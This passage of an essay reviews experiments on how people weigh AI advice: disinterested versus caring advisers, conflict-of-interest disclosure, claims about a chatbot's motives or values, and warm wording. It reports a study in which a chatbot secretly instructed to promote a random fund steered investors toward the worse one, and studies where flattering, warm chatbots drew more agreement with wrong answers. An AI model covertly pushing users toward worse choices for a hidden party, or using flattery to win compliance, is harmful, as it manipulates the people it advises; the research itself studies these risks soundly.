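An opponent described as selfish wants the money, and so has a reason to act against the participant that an indifferent adviser would lack. Nobody played with an AI described as having no aims, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted it more like the partner or more like the opponent. In this game, almost nothing matters except the other player's goodwill, whereas someone asking a factual question also needs an adviser who knows the answer.

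### Less fear of being judged

A lack of motives could also help by making people more candid, which neither argument mentions. The patient may hesitate to tell her surgeon that she gave up her exercises after a week, because she thinks he will judge her. She may tell a chatbot more readily.

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, examined this fear in people seeking emotional support. In a pilot study, 199 people rated how capable they expected humans and AI systems to be of judging people negatively. On a seven-point scale, humans averaged 6.20 and AI averaged 3.76. The gap for empathy was larger, at 6.41 and 2.69. So people expected AI to be less critical of them but also less concerned about them.

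They then ran six studies with 3,341 participants. In the first, 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a bookshop because of a traffic jam and listened to a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. Participants wrote about what had happened and heard the same supportive message, attributed to either a co-worker or an AI. On a five-point scale, their fear of being judged averaged 3.45 if they thought a co-worker had replied and 3.00 if they thought an AI had, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. People who thought the support came from an AI also felt less anxious and stressed.

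In a second study, with 1,099 people, a stranger on a support hotline aroused almost as much fear as a co-worker, and the AI again aroused less. This suggests that the first result wasn't only due to people particularly minding what a colleague thinks of them. A third study found the same difference between humans and the AI when people discussed their own bad experiences in live conversations.

Raveendhran and Foulk studied comfort after minor slights, not advice, and measured only what people reported feeling immediately afterwards. But they cite earlier research in which people were more willing to disclose sensitive information to a virtual interviewer than to a real one. If patients also tell a chatbot more about their situation, it can give them better advice. In the weighting formula, the adviser's own error variance would fall, even though the adviser cares no more than before. People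 might also find it easier to reject a chatbot's advice if they don't worry about what it will think of them.

### Whose interests the chatbot serves

An adviser's lack of motives is a good reason to trust its advice only if nobody else's interests affect that advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested what happens when they do. Investors chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%.

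Which fund was better depended only on the size of each payment. Before any change in the index, the first fund left 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units of a 100-unit payment, and the second left 94 × 0.97 = 91.2. With a 45-unit payment, the first left 39.1 and the second 37.8. Changes in the index affected both funds equally, so each investor had a correct choice that didn't depend on their values or attitude to risk.

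Some investors could ask a chatbot for advice. It ran on GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, which picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to. In the experiment, they instead instructed it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, and didn't tell investors.

The researchers presented the chatbot neutrally to one group of investors. They told a second group that their bank had provided it, and that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. Greubel and colleagues expected this information to make investors more sceptical. The participant did earn £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the chatbot was promoting. A third group chatted with human advisers, mostly without financial training, who earned the same bonus, and these investors also knew about it.

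Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how this changed with advice.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human with a bonus | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot steered people towards the worse fund as effectively as towards the better one, and telling them about the bank's interest made no detectable difference. The estimates don't rule out that this warning reduced the chatbot's 29-percentage-point pull towards the worse fund by up to about 10 points. Even investors who usually chose well without advice were vulnerable. Among those who had chosen to invest larger amounts, 88% picked the better fund without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

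So a system can have the right answer and nothing to gain from the choice, and still mislead people because someone else instructed it to. Garvey makes a similar point about offers, warning consumers that there is "probably somebody behind the scenes" setting up the algorithm. In the University of Kentucky's *AI Bot vs. Live Agent*, Garvey calls the risk a "blind spot" that might lead people to accept an offer from an AI that they would refuse from a human.

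Greubel's result doesn't prove that investors had this blind spot. They knew that the bank had an interest in their choice, but not which fund would pay the bonus, so they didn't know which way to correct for it. Some may have assumed that the bank earned more from the fund the chatbot didn't recommend. The bank's name may also have made the chatbot seem more expert, offsetting any suspicion. In a clearer test, researchers would tell investors that the bank profits from the fund its chatbot recommends. Greubel and colleagues do cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which chatbots persuaded people to choose sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

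It is also unclear whether investors followed the chatbot more than the humans because they thought it had no motives. An AI model that rated the conversations without being told which advisers were human found the chatbot more persuasive, at 6.2 out of 9 against 4.7, and this difference accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage. Greubel and colleagues can't rule out that people also thought an AI more objective, because they didn't give the same advice under different labels. An exploratory group of professional financial advisers persuaded more investors than the untrained advisers did. When the professionals promoted the worse fund, only 38.4% of investors chose the better one, which is close to the chatbots' figures. Much of the difference between the chatbots and the untrained advisers may therefore reflect skill at arguing.

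### When human advisers disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure often works badly with human advisers too. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people earned money for estimating the value of a jar of coins accurately, with help from advisers who sometimes had a conflict of interest. Even when people knew about the conflict, they didn't discount the biased advice enough. Disclosure also led advisers to exaggerate more, partly to offset the discounting they expected and partly because they felt that the warning gave them permission.

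Suppose a jar holds $20 and someone's first guess is correct. An adviser who gains from high estimates says $24, and the person gives this a weight of 0.5 and ends up at $22. If the adviser has to disclose the conflict of interest, the person might lower the weight to 0.3. But if the adviser now says $30, the final estimate is $23, which is less accurate even though the person was more sceptical of the advice.

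People discount biased advice too little partly because they find it hard to disregard a number once they have heard it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the dissertation that includes the coin experiment, Cain describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a date. They then estimated when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe, and their answers shifted towards that date. If people can't ignore a number they know is meaningless, they will probably struggle to ignore one from a biased adviser, and the same should apply to a chatbot's numbers.

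Other effects of disclosure depend on the adviser being a person. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh, half of them as advisers. The other half chose between two dice, each with its own list of prizes. In a pilot study, 98% of people preferred the prizes for die A. Some advisers, however, could win a prize only if the other person chose die B. The person choosing saw both lists and decided in front of the adviser.

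The share of choosers who took the worse die was 42% when advisers kept this conflict to themselves and 76% when they disclosed it. Yet disclosure made choosers less likely to agree that the adviser had put their interests first, at least among those whose adviser recommended die B.

Sah and colleagues compare this to giving money to a beggar. Once both people know that the adviser will benefit, a disclosure can sound like a request for a favour. Across six experiments, the pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. The same three researchers found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that people may also worry that refusing advice after a disclosure will seem like accusing the adviser of bias.

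These social pressures should be weaker with a chatbot, because people don't usually expect it to want a favour or take offence. That would be an advantage of an adviser without motives. But social pressure can't explain the results of Greubel's experiment, because the investors didn't know which choice would please the bank and so couldn't have done it a favour. The chatbot influenced them anyway, probably because it made a convincing case that they didn't check.

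Disclosure can also make an adviser seem more knowledgeable. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that when a blogger disclosed a conflict of interest, readers trusted the blogger's expertise more and considered the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

Some experiments on disclosure have had more encouraging results. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these tend to make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. Doctors' biases are usually harder to see, even for the doctors themselves.

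### Which decisions favour which adviser

None of these experiments compared the quality of advice from a caring adviser and a disinterested one on the same question, so any division between the two is partly a matter of judgement.

A disinterested adviser seems preferable when human advisers would profit from one of the options and the right answer doesn't depend on the advice-taker's values, as in the choice between Greubel's funds. Once an adviser has worked out the fees correctly and reported them honestly, concern for the investor adds nothing. A disinterested AI may also be better for questions that people are embarrassed to ask a person, and for recommendations they would feel awkward about refusing. But these advantages depend on the AI being free of other people's interests. If the patient's chatbot belongs to a clinic that sells knee operations, she should treat its advice much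 as she would treat the clinic's.

A caring adviser has more to offer when the task is to find out what matters to someone or to act for them in unforeseen situations. Li and Bitterly's results fit this, although they show only whom workers trust, which may not be who would serve them better. A frightened patient may need a friend's comfort but get a better estimate of her infection risk from a source with no stake in her decision and no wish to reassure her.

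Her decision about the operation involves both kinds of question. She could get the recovery times and complication rates from a disinterested source, then discuss whether the risk is worth taking with someone who cares about her. Li and Bitterly similarly recommend that employers leave schedules to AI, and career advice and crises to people.

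## Telling people that an AI cares or shares their values

A company can easily tell the patient with the bad knee that its chatbot cares about her, though it would struggle to prove it. It could also tell her that the chatbot never lies or that it shares her priorities. To learn how such descriptions affect people, researchers have to change what users believe about an AI without changing the AI. Giving a chatbot a warmer tone is a different experiment because it also changes the chatbot's words.

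### One chatbot, three descriptions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, one group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it meant well and cared about users' wellbeing, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Pataranutaporn explained in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* that the idea came from the placebo effect. If a sugar pill can help patients who believe in it, a description might do something similar for a chatbot.

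Of the participants, 160 talked to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and 150 talked to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The GPT-3 users gave these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Told it had no motives | Told it cared | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is trustworthy | 4.59 | 5.13 | 3.81 |
| It is empathetic | 4.15 | 5.24 | 3.88 |
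| It gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 4.52 | 3.58 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | 3.89 | 4.83 | 3.83 |
| It was generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.96 | 4.50 |

The three groups differed significantly on every statement except the last, but that test doesn't show which groups differed. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, the caring description raised ratings of empathy by 1.09 points (p ≈ 0.002) and of effectiveness by 0.87 (p ≈ 0.02) compared with the no-motive description. Trust was 0.54 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). The manipulative description lowered trust by 0.78 points but hardly changed how effective people thought the advice was.

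Telling people that GPT-3 cared made its advice seem better, even though the model was the same. People who believe that an AI adviser cares may also come to think it more competent, as with human advisers.

The descriptions had no detectable effect on any of these ratings of ELIZA. Its average trustworthiness rating was 1.88 among people who thought it had no motives and 1.83 among those who had read that it cared. ELIZA users strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense, and reading that it cared didn't make up for that.

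### Who believed the descriptions

According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people who read that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those who read that it had no motives and 44% of those who read that it was manipulative. But the averages in the supplementary data imply that only 16 GPT-3 users and 17 ELIZA users thought their chatbot was manipulative, so at most a third of the 99 people who read that description can have believed it, rather than 44%. The averages also imply that only 15 ELIZA users thought it cared, so the 88% figure can hold only for GPT-3. Pataranutaporn and colleagues may have counted belief differently for the published percentages.

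On either count, people accepted the positive description of GPT-3 much more readily than the negative one. Liu suggested to MIT News that a warning makes people form their own opinion instead of adopting the one they read. Judging from the data, 78 GPT-3 users thought it had caring motives, but only 54 had read that it did, so at least 24 formed this favourable opinion themselves after reading something else.

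When the researchers grouped people by what they believed, the differences were much larger. GPT-3 users who thought it cared rated its trustworthiness at 5.17, compared with 4.37 among those who thought it had no motives and 2.38 among those who thought it was manipulative. But the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions, not the beliefs, and they asked about motives after the conversation. Someone who enjoyed the chat might conclude both that the chatbot cared and that it was trustworthy. The smaller differences in the table are therefore better evidence of the effect of believing that a chatbot cares.

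### How a belief can change the advice

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also describe a feedback loop between what users believed and how the conversation went. They used software to score each message from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Among people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, the messages on both sides became more negative as the conversation went on, with the users' scores falling by about 0.1 over fifty messages. GPT-3 bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a hostile question may draw a defensive answer, which then seems to confirm the user's suspicion. Among people who distrusted ELIZA, the scores showed no such decline.

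The evidence for a matching upward spiral is weak. Among people who thought GPT-3 cared, its replies became slightly more positive by one measure (p = 0.04) and narrowly missed significance by another (p = 0.06). The users' own messages showed no trend, so they can't have made the replies more positive. The downward trend is clearer, but it is based on those 16 people.

People's beliefs about a modern chatbot may change the advice it gives them, which would make it harder to measure how much weight they give that advice. A patient who thinks a chatbot intends to harm her may write curt questions and leave out details, and so get worse advice than someone who trusts it. Her belief would then affect both the advice and the weight she gives it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show everyone the same reply.

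Pataranutaporn and colleagues warned that flattering descriptions of a chatbot could lead people to follow incorrect advice, but their experiment didn't measure whether anyone followed the chatbot's advice. Participants had no decision of their own to revise, and the closest question they were asked was whether they would recommend the chatbot to a friend.

The result is also dated. GPT-3 users mostly agreed that it was repetitive, which is much less true of current models. If descriptions have more effect when the AI is more capable, as the contrast with ELIZA suggests, they might matter more today. But they might also matter less, because many people now have a lot of experience with chatbots to weigh against a description, and people in 2023 had little. Samson and Zaleskiewicz's 2026 trust game shows that a sentence about an AI's aims can still affect what people do with money, but it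 compared an AI described as well-meaning with one described as selfish.

### Agreement, principle and concern

A developer could make three claims about a chatbot's values. It might say that the chatbot ranks family above career, as the user does. It might say that the chatbot tells the truth even when it is unwelcome, which is a value commitment. Or it might say that the chatbot wants things to go well for the user, which is care. The first kind of claim can be true without the second, because a chatbot could agree with a patient that mountaineering is worth some pain and still lie to her about the risks.

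Most experiments on AI and values have concerned whether the AI shares a person's values. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, had 89 people imagine rescuing a hostage with advice from five AI agents. Participants first filled in a questionnaire that ranked ten basic values, such as security and achievement. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added advice that appealed to two of the values. These ranged from the participant's two highest values for one agent to the two lowest for another.

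This didn't work as intended, because people felt they had more in common with the agents that appealed to their third- to sixth-ranked values than with the one that appealed to their top two. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that a general questionnaire didn't measure what people value in a hostage rescue, where security may matter more than usual. Similarly, the patient might value adventure above safety in most of her life but not in an operating theatre.

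The only evidence left was a correlation. People trusted an agent more if they thought its values were like theirs (a rank correlation of 0.46), but someone who liked an agent's suggestion might have rated the agent highly on both. Perceived similarity correlated about as strongly with perceived benevolence (0.47). People may therefore treat "it thinks like me" and "it wishes me well" as the same thing, even though the agents differed only in the values they appealed to.

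A difference in values may also go unnoticed when little is at stake. In simulations from *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a person's trust in a robot with different values stayed high when there was little danger and fell when there was more. Trust could also be very low when values were shared. This happened when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious, because bolder choices often had better short-term results and the robot seemed too cautious. These findings are predictions based on the simulation's assumptions, not observations of people.

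*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?* (Narayanan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measured decisions instead of trust. Participants faced dilemmas about who should receive a kidney, with either no advice or recommendations from an AI whose ethical values were similar to or different from their own. The AI with different values had more influence on decisions overall. But when the AI disagreed with participants, they were more likely to change their decision if its values were similar to theirs.

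Both findings can be true because a like-minded AI disagrees less often. Suppose it disagrees with someone in 20 of 100 cases and changes her mind in 8 of them. An AI with different values might disagree in 60 cases and change her mind in 15. The second AI changes nearly twice as many decisions, but its switch fraction is 0.25, compared with 0.4 for the like-minded AI.

Narayanan and colleagues attribute the higher switching rate to the values the AI displayed in its recommendations, not to any belief that the AI was similar. If so, just telling people that an AI shares their values might not have the same effect. The like-minded AI may also have disagreed with people mostly about close cases, where they are easier to persuade.

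### Sharing someone's reasons or their conclusion

An adviser can share someone's values and still recommend something they would reject. In their study of people choosing among three AI advisers, Park and colleagues separated the adviser's decision from its reasons. Participants in the United States and Britain filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with two options and two conflicting values. In one, the user must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work.

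The researchers used each person's questionnaire to decide which option their values favoured. Someone who put kindness above achievement would have seen advice like this:

| What matched the participant's values | Advice about Maya's party | Share of choices, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | Stay at home, because you'll be a better friend if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |
| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows Maya that you care | 31% |
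| Decision only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |

When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar dilemma, they most often picked the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. Its lead over each of the others was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative, as long as the adviser argues for it in terms they accept.

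Shared reasons alone did not clearly make an adviser more attractive. When two advisers both recommended the favoured option, people chose the one with matching reasons 31% of the time and the other 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants never saw an adviser that differed from them on both the decision and the reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of the preference came from the unexpected decision alone.

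It's also unclear whether the decision was unwelcome, because the questionnaire measured people's values, not what they would do about Maya's party. Many kind people would rather stay at home, and they may have been glad to be told that this was the kind thing to do.

The preference weakened when people chose an adviser for new tasks without seeing its advice first. The balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that also shared their decision, and no adviser was reliably ahead. Participants could also reject all three advisers in these tasks. The third of participants with the strongest value preferences did so 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the third with the weakest. For drafting a message to a friend, the figures were 41% and 16%. People with firm priorities may be less willing to involve an AI, even one that seems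 to share those priorities.

All of these choices were hypothetical, and participants didn't have to follow or reject advice. The advisers never claimed to be honest or to care about the participant. The experiment varied only whether the advisers agreed with the participant's values.

### When people see a list of the AI's values

Showing people a list of an AI's values can make them rely on it less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States each wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for leave, while OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of "the AI's values", which showed GPT-4o's answers to 15 survey questions on topics such as family, religion and trust.

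Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the AI. It averaged 0.364 among people who saw no values and 0.238 among those who saw the chart and then started writing. Two other groups answered the survey themselves first. One then saw the AI's answers alone, and the other saw them beside their own. Neither group relied on the AI significantly less than the people who saw no values, although the researchers had expected the direct comparison to have the greatest effect.

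The statistical evidence for the main result is weaker than it looks, because the analysis treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them. If each person relied on the AI to a similar degree in both texts, the difference might not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

The AI's behaviour probably doesn't explain the result, because everyone had the same model and most of its suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart. Perhaps people who had thought of the AI as a neutral tool took the chart as a sign that it had a point of view. In the weighting formula, that would raise B, the variance of an unpredictable slant. If so, a developer that advertises its AI's values might make users warier, even if the values are good.

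People whose own answers differed more from the AI's relied on it less, mainly because of differences on social questions. This fits the idea that agreement encourages reliance, but the researchers didn't vary agreement or adjust for country. Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI and Americans 18%, so the same pattern could appear if Indian participants' values were closer to the AI's, even if agreement had no effect on reliance.

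People writing an essay about their favourite food also aren't seeking advice on a decision, and they may reject a suggestion only because they want to sound like themselves.

### What a published statement of values tells a user

AI companies publish much longer statements than Gao's chart. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it calls a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

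In its summary of the constitution, Anthropic refers to the high standards of honesty "we want Claude to hold". This describes a commitment to a principle that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the document, and it promises to be open about the gaps, for example in the reports it publishes on its models. The constitution is therefore direct evidence of Anthropic's aims, but only indirect evidence of how Claude will answer the patient's question about her knee.

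How much she should learn from such a statement depends on whether a company with a less honest model would have published the same thing. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a chatbot will tell her unwelcome truths. If 95% of companies with such a chatbot would publish a commitment to honesty, and so would 80% of companies without one, Bayes' rule raises her estimate only to

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80) = 0.64

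Suppose instead that she learns the chatbot has passed a test of telling people unwelcome truths. If 95% of chatbots with the commitment would pass but only 30% of the others, her estimate rises from 60% to 83%. These numbers are invented, but a good test is hard for a dishonest model to pass, while almost any company can publish a statement of good values. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it was also releasing early results on how well its models followed the document. Users learn more from such results than from the document itself, especially if outsiders can repeat the tests.

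A published statement is still worth more than a slogan. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution in training, so the text partly shapes how Claude behaves. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, which makes it less likely to be pure marketing. A detailed public statement is also arguably a commitment in Hawley's sense, which users and journalists can hold the company to.

The patient also needs to know whether the statement applies to the chatbot she is using. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. She also can't learn from a developer's statement what a clinic using the model has instructed its chatbot to recommend.

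If a developer trains a model on a description of an honest and caring adviser, the model will probably describe itself that way when a user asks, whether or not the training has worked in other respects. Anthropic deliberately uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for Claude, partly because it thinks that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. The January version of Claude's constitution (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists several Claude models among its authors. So when Claude tells a user that it values honesty, she learns little that she couldn't have learned from the constitution.

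Gao's participants read survey answers, not the constitution or the Model Spec, so the study doesn't show whether reading either document changes how much people rely on an AI. A promise to tell the truth might reassure people where a list of opinions about religion and family put them off. Researchers could test this by giving three groups the same advice, some of it wrong, and telling one group that the AI is committed to honesty, another that it cares about them, and the third nothing about its values.

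## Warm wording from AI systems and what users do with the advice

A company can also make a chatbot seem caring without claiming anything about its motives. Before advising the patient to postpone her operation, the chatbot might tell her she has asked a great question, sympathise about her knee and add a smiling emoji. If the recommendation and the reasons for it stay the same, these additions give her no new medical information. She may still come to believe the chatbot cares about her, or she may just find it pleasant.

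Experiments have had mixed results on whether warm wording makes people follow an AI system's advice more. The largest effects on decisions come from experiments that changed much more than the tone.

### A friendly assistant and a flood budget

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in Britain about an invented city planning new flood barriers. Experts wanted the city to set money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

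The assistant always used the same prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For half of the participants, it also praised their questions and used emojis. Separately, it explained its points to half of all participants with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, which made four versions in total.

| Version | Warmth of the answers (1 to 7) | Fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
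|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not personalised | 4.24 | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, personalised | 4.73 | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not personalised | 5.37 | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, personalised | 5.46 | 8.2 points | 56% |

Without personalisation, warmth made the assistant less persuasive (β = −0.150, p = 0.031). With personalisation, the warm version did slightly better than the neutral one, but the difference could be due to chance. Averaged over both, warmth had no detectable effect on confidence in the experts (p = 0.43), so the experiment doesn't show that warmth generally makes an assistant less persuasive. The negative effect may also be smaller than estimated. The sample was large enough to detect reliably only effects of about 0.20 or more, and weaker effects detected in a sample of that size tend to be overestimated.

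Warmth made no detectable difference to people's decisions. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it changed their minds. With the personalised and unpersonalised versions combined, 57.1% of approvers switched after talking to a neutral assistant and 57.0% after talking to a warm one. Because of sampling error with 291 approvers, the true difference could be as large as about 11 percentage points in either direction.

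Yazan and colleagues suggest that the shifts in confidence were too small to reverse many yes-or-no choices. Also, nobody in the experiment would suffer from a flood or pay for the barriers.

### Which kind of trust predicted the decision

After deciding, participants rated their "emotional trust" in the assistant (feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on it) and their "competent trust" in it. Only competent trust significantly predicted whether they rejected the budget (β = 0.209, p = 0.040, against β = 0.114, p = 0.24 for emotional trust).

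One explanation is that people wanted to get the budget right, and feeling comfortable with an adviser doesn't help with that. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Linne and colleagues in which people motivated to be accurate found competent but cold sources more persuasive than warm but incompetent ones.

But the name "competent trust" is misleading. Participants rated whether the assistant gave unbiased information, was honest and had integrity, but not whether it knew much about floods. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues' model, these ratings measure integrity rather than ability. People may therefore have followed the assistant because they thought it was telling the truth rather than because they thought it was skilled.

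The contrast between the two kinds of trust is also uncertain. The two ratings shared about 60% of their variation, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the estimated effects are too close to show that one kind matters more. Participants rated their trust after making their final decision, so some may have chosen ratings that justified it.

Warmth had no detectable effect on either kind of trust, perhaps because the neutral assistant was already warm enough. Across its two versions, people rated its answers at 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 5.41 for the warm assistant. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, raising a chatbot's warmth above a medium level also did not increase trust.

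These ratings cover how warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic the answers were. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought the assistant wanted things to go well for them, so the experiment shows that perceived warmth rose but not whether perceived care did.

### A friendly chatbot that is sometimes wrong

The same three researchers did find some effect of warmth in a quiz. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. For the mirror question, its correct answer was bottlenose dolphins and its incorrect one was Asian elephants. Participants could check its answers with a search engine, another chatbot or anything else they liked.

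The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers, so the facts stayed the same. It began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, people were more likely to choose its answer if it was warm (p = 0.030). Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreement, so someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one.

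The estimated effect of warmth on agreement was almost as large when the chatbot was right (0.66) as when it was wrong (0.72), though the effect for right answers just missed significance (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often conflicted with what people found elsewhere, and that warmth swayed people who were unsure. The difference between the two estimates is too small to support an explanation that applies mainly to wrong answers. For all six questions together, the evidence that warmth increased agreement is weak (p = 0.077).

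The analysis also adjusted for how much people trusted chatbots in general and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants rated both after seeing at least some of its answers. If the chatbot's tone affected those ratings, adjusting for them could make the effect of warmth look larger or smaller than it was.

Although people agreed more often with the warm chatbot's mistakes, their accuracy was not detectably lower. One reason may be that each question had two other wrong options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another. Warmth also didn't detectably change how often people checked the chatbot's answers.

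When Yazan and colleagues asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth, and four of those saw it as a reason to trust the chatbot less. They infer that warmth influences people without their noticing. That may be true, but people would also fail to mention warmth if it hadn't affected them.

### Moral dilemmas and a warm tone that people didn't notice

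*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, directly measured how much weight people gave to advice. In the experiment, 108 people answered four moral dilemmas on a scale from 0 to 100. They decided, for example, whether a junior accountant should report a boss who had misstated the firm's expenses, and which of two patients should get the only intensive-care bed.

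A chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then recommended and argued for an answer that was usually 15 to 20 points from the participant's own. Participants could argue back before giving their final answer. One version of the chatbot expressed care and sympathy, another used "we" and treated the dilemma as a shared problem, and a third was formal and impersonal. The chatbot wrote its own arguments, so their substance was only roughly the same across versions.

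The mean weight was 0.26 for the warm version, 0.14 for the "we" version and 0.19 for the formal one, and these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of warmth. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the true effect of the warm version relative to the formal one could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.21, enough to double the weight.

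The result is even less informative about perceived care because the manipulation checks failed. People rated the warm version's warmth at 4.0 out of 7 and the formal version's at 4.4. If they didn't find the warm version any warmer, there is little reason to think they believed it cared about them more. We would then expect them to give both versions' advice similar weight whether or not perceived care matters.

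The instructions did change how the chatbot wrote. The "we" version used the first person plural about once every 54 words, while the formal version almost never used it. Oleksa suggests that the formal version may still have seemed personable, that frequent users may expect chatbots to sound friendly, or that people may have forgotten the tone because they rated it only after all four dilemmas.

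People also talked for longer with the warm version, typically exchanging three turns with it, compared with one for each of the others. But those who talked for longer didn't give the advice more weight. The patient might likewise enjoy confiding in a sympathetic chatbot about her knee and still do what she had already planned.

In an exploratory analysis, the 53 people who had been less confident in their first answers gave the warm chatbot's advice a weight of 0.28 and the formal chatbot's 0.11 (p = 0.031). Among the more confident, the weights were 0.23 for the warm chatbot and 0.26 for the formal one. The difference among the less confident doesn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons. Oleksa made about sixteen of this kind, so chance alone would produce roughly one with a p-value below 0.05. A real difference would make sense, though, because people who are unsure may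 be easier to influence.

Much of the warm version's advantage came from the accountant dilemma, where the weights were 0.62 and 0.33. The analysis excluded 33 of the 108 answers to that dilemma, mainly because people had already chosen the end of the scale that the chatbot favoured, so it had nothing further to recommend.

A pilot with 12 people suggests that how a chatbot responds to disagreement can matter more than its tone. The pilot chatbot never changed its recommendation, and people moved away from that recommendation in about 27% of cases. Some called the chatbot stubborn, and one complained that it tried to be agreeable but wouldn't change its position. Oleksa therefore allowed the chatbot in the main experiment to concede a little when someone raised a new point.

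### When more is at stake

Su varied the risk as well as the tone in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*. In the experiment, 227 Americans read a conversation between a chatbot and a woman called Anna, who asked about either a security alert or wearing a mask on the bus. In the high-risk version of the security alert, someone had tried to break into her account and data breaches had exposed her password. In the low-risk version, Google had only sent her a general warning.

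The precise chatbot gave Anna a list of steps. The supportive one first acknowledged her unease and asked what worried her most. Participants then rated how likely they would be to follow the advice in her place. This rating measures intention, which is closer to a decision than trust is, but nobody had to act on it.

The supportive style raised "affective trust" by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.044). The questions covered whether the AI would want to listen and would respond in a caring way, so this measure is closer to perceived care than ratings of friendliness are. The supportive style seemed to lower trust in the chatbot's competence and reliability by 0.26 points, though that could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

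People who thought the chatbot competent and reliable were more likely to say they would follow its advice, whether the risk was low or high. Affective trust predicted this only when the risk was low. Each extra point of affective trust was associated with a 0.29-point rise in the stated likelihood of following the advice at low risk and a 0.06-point fall at high risk, a significant difference (p = 0.011).

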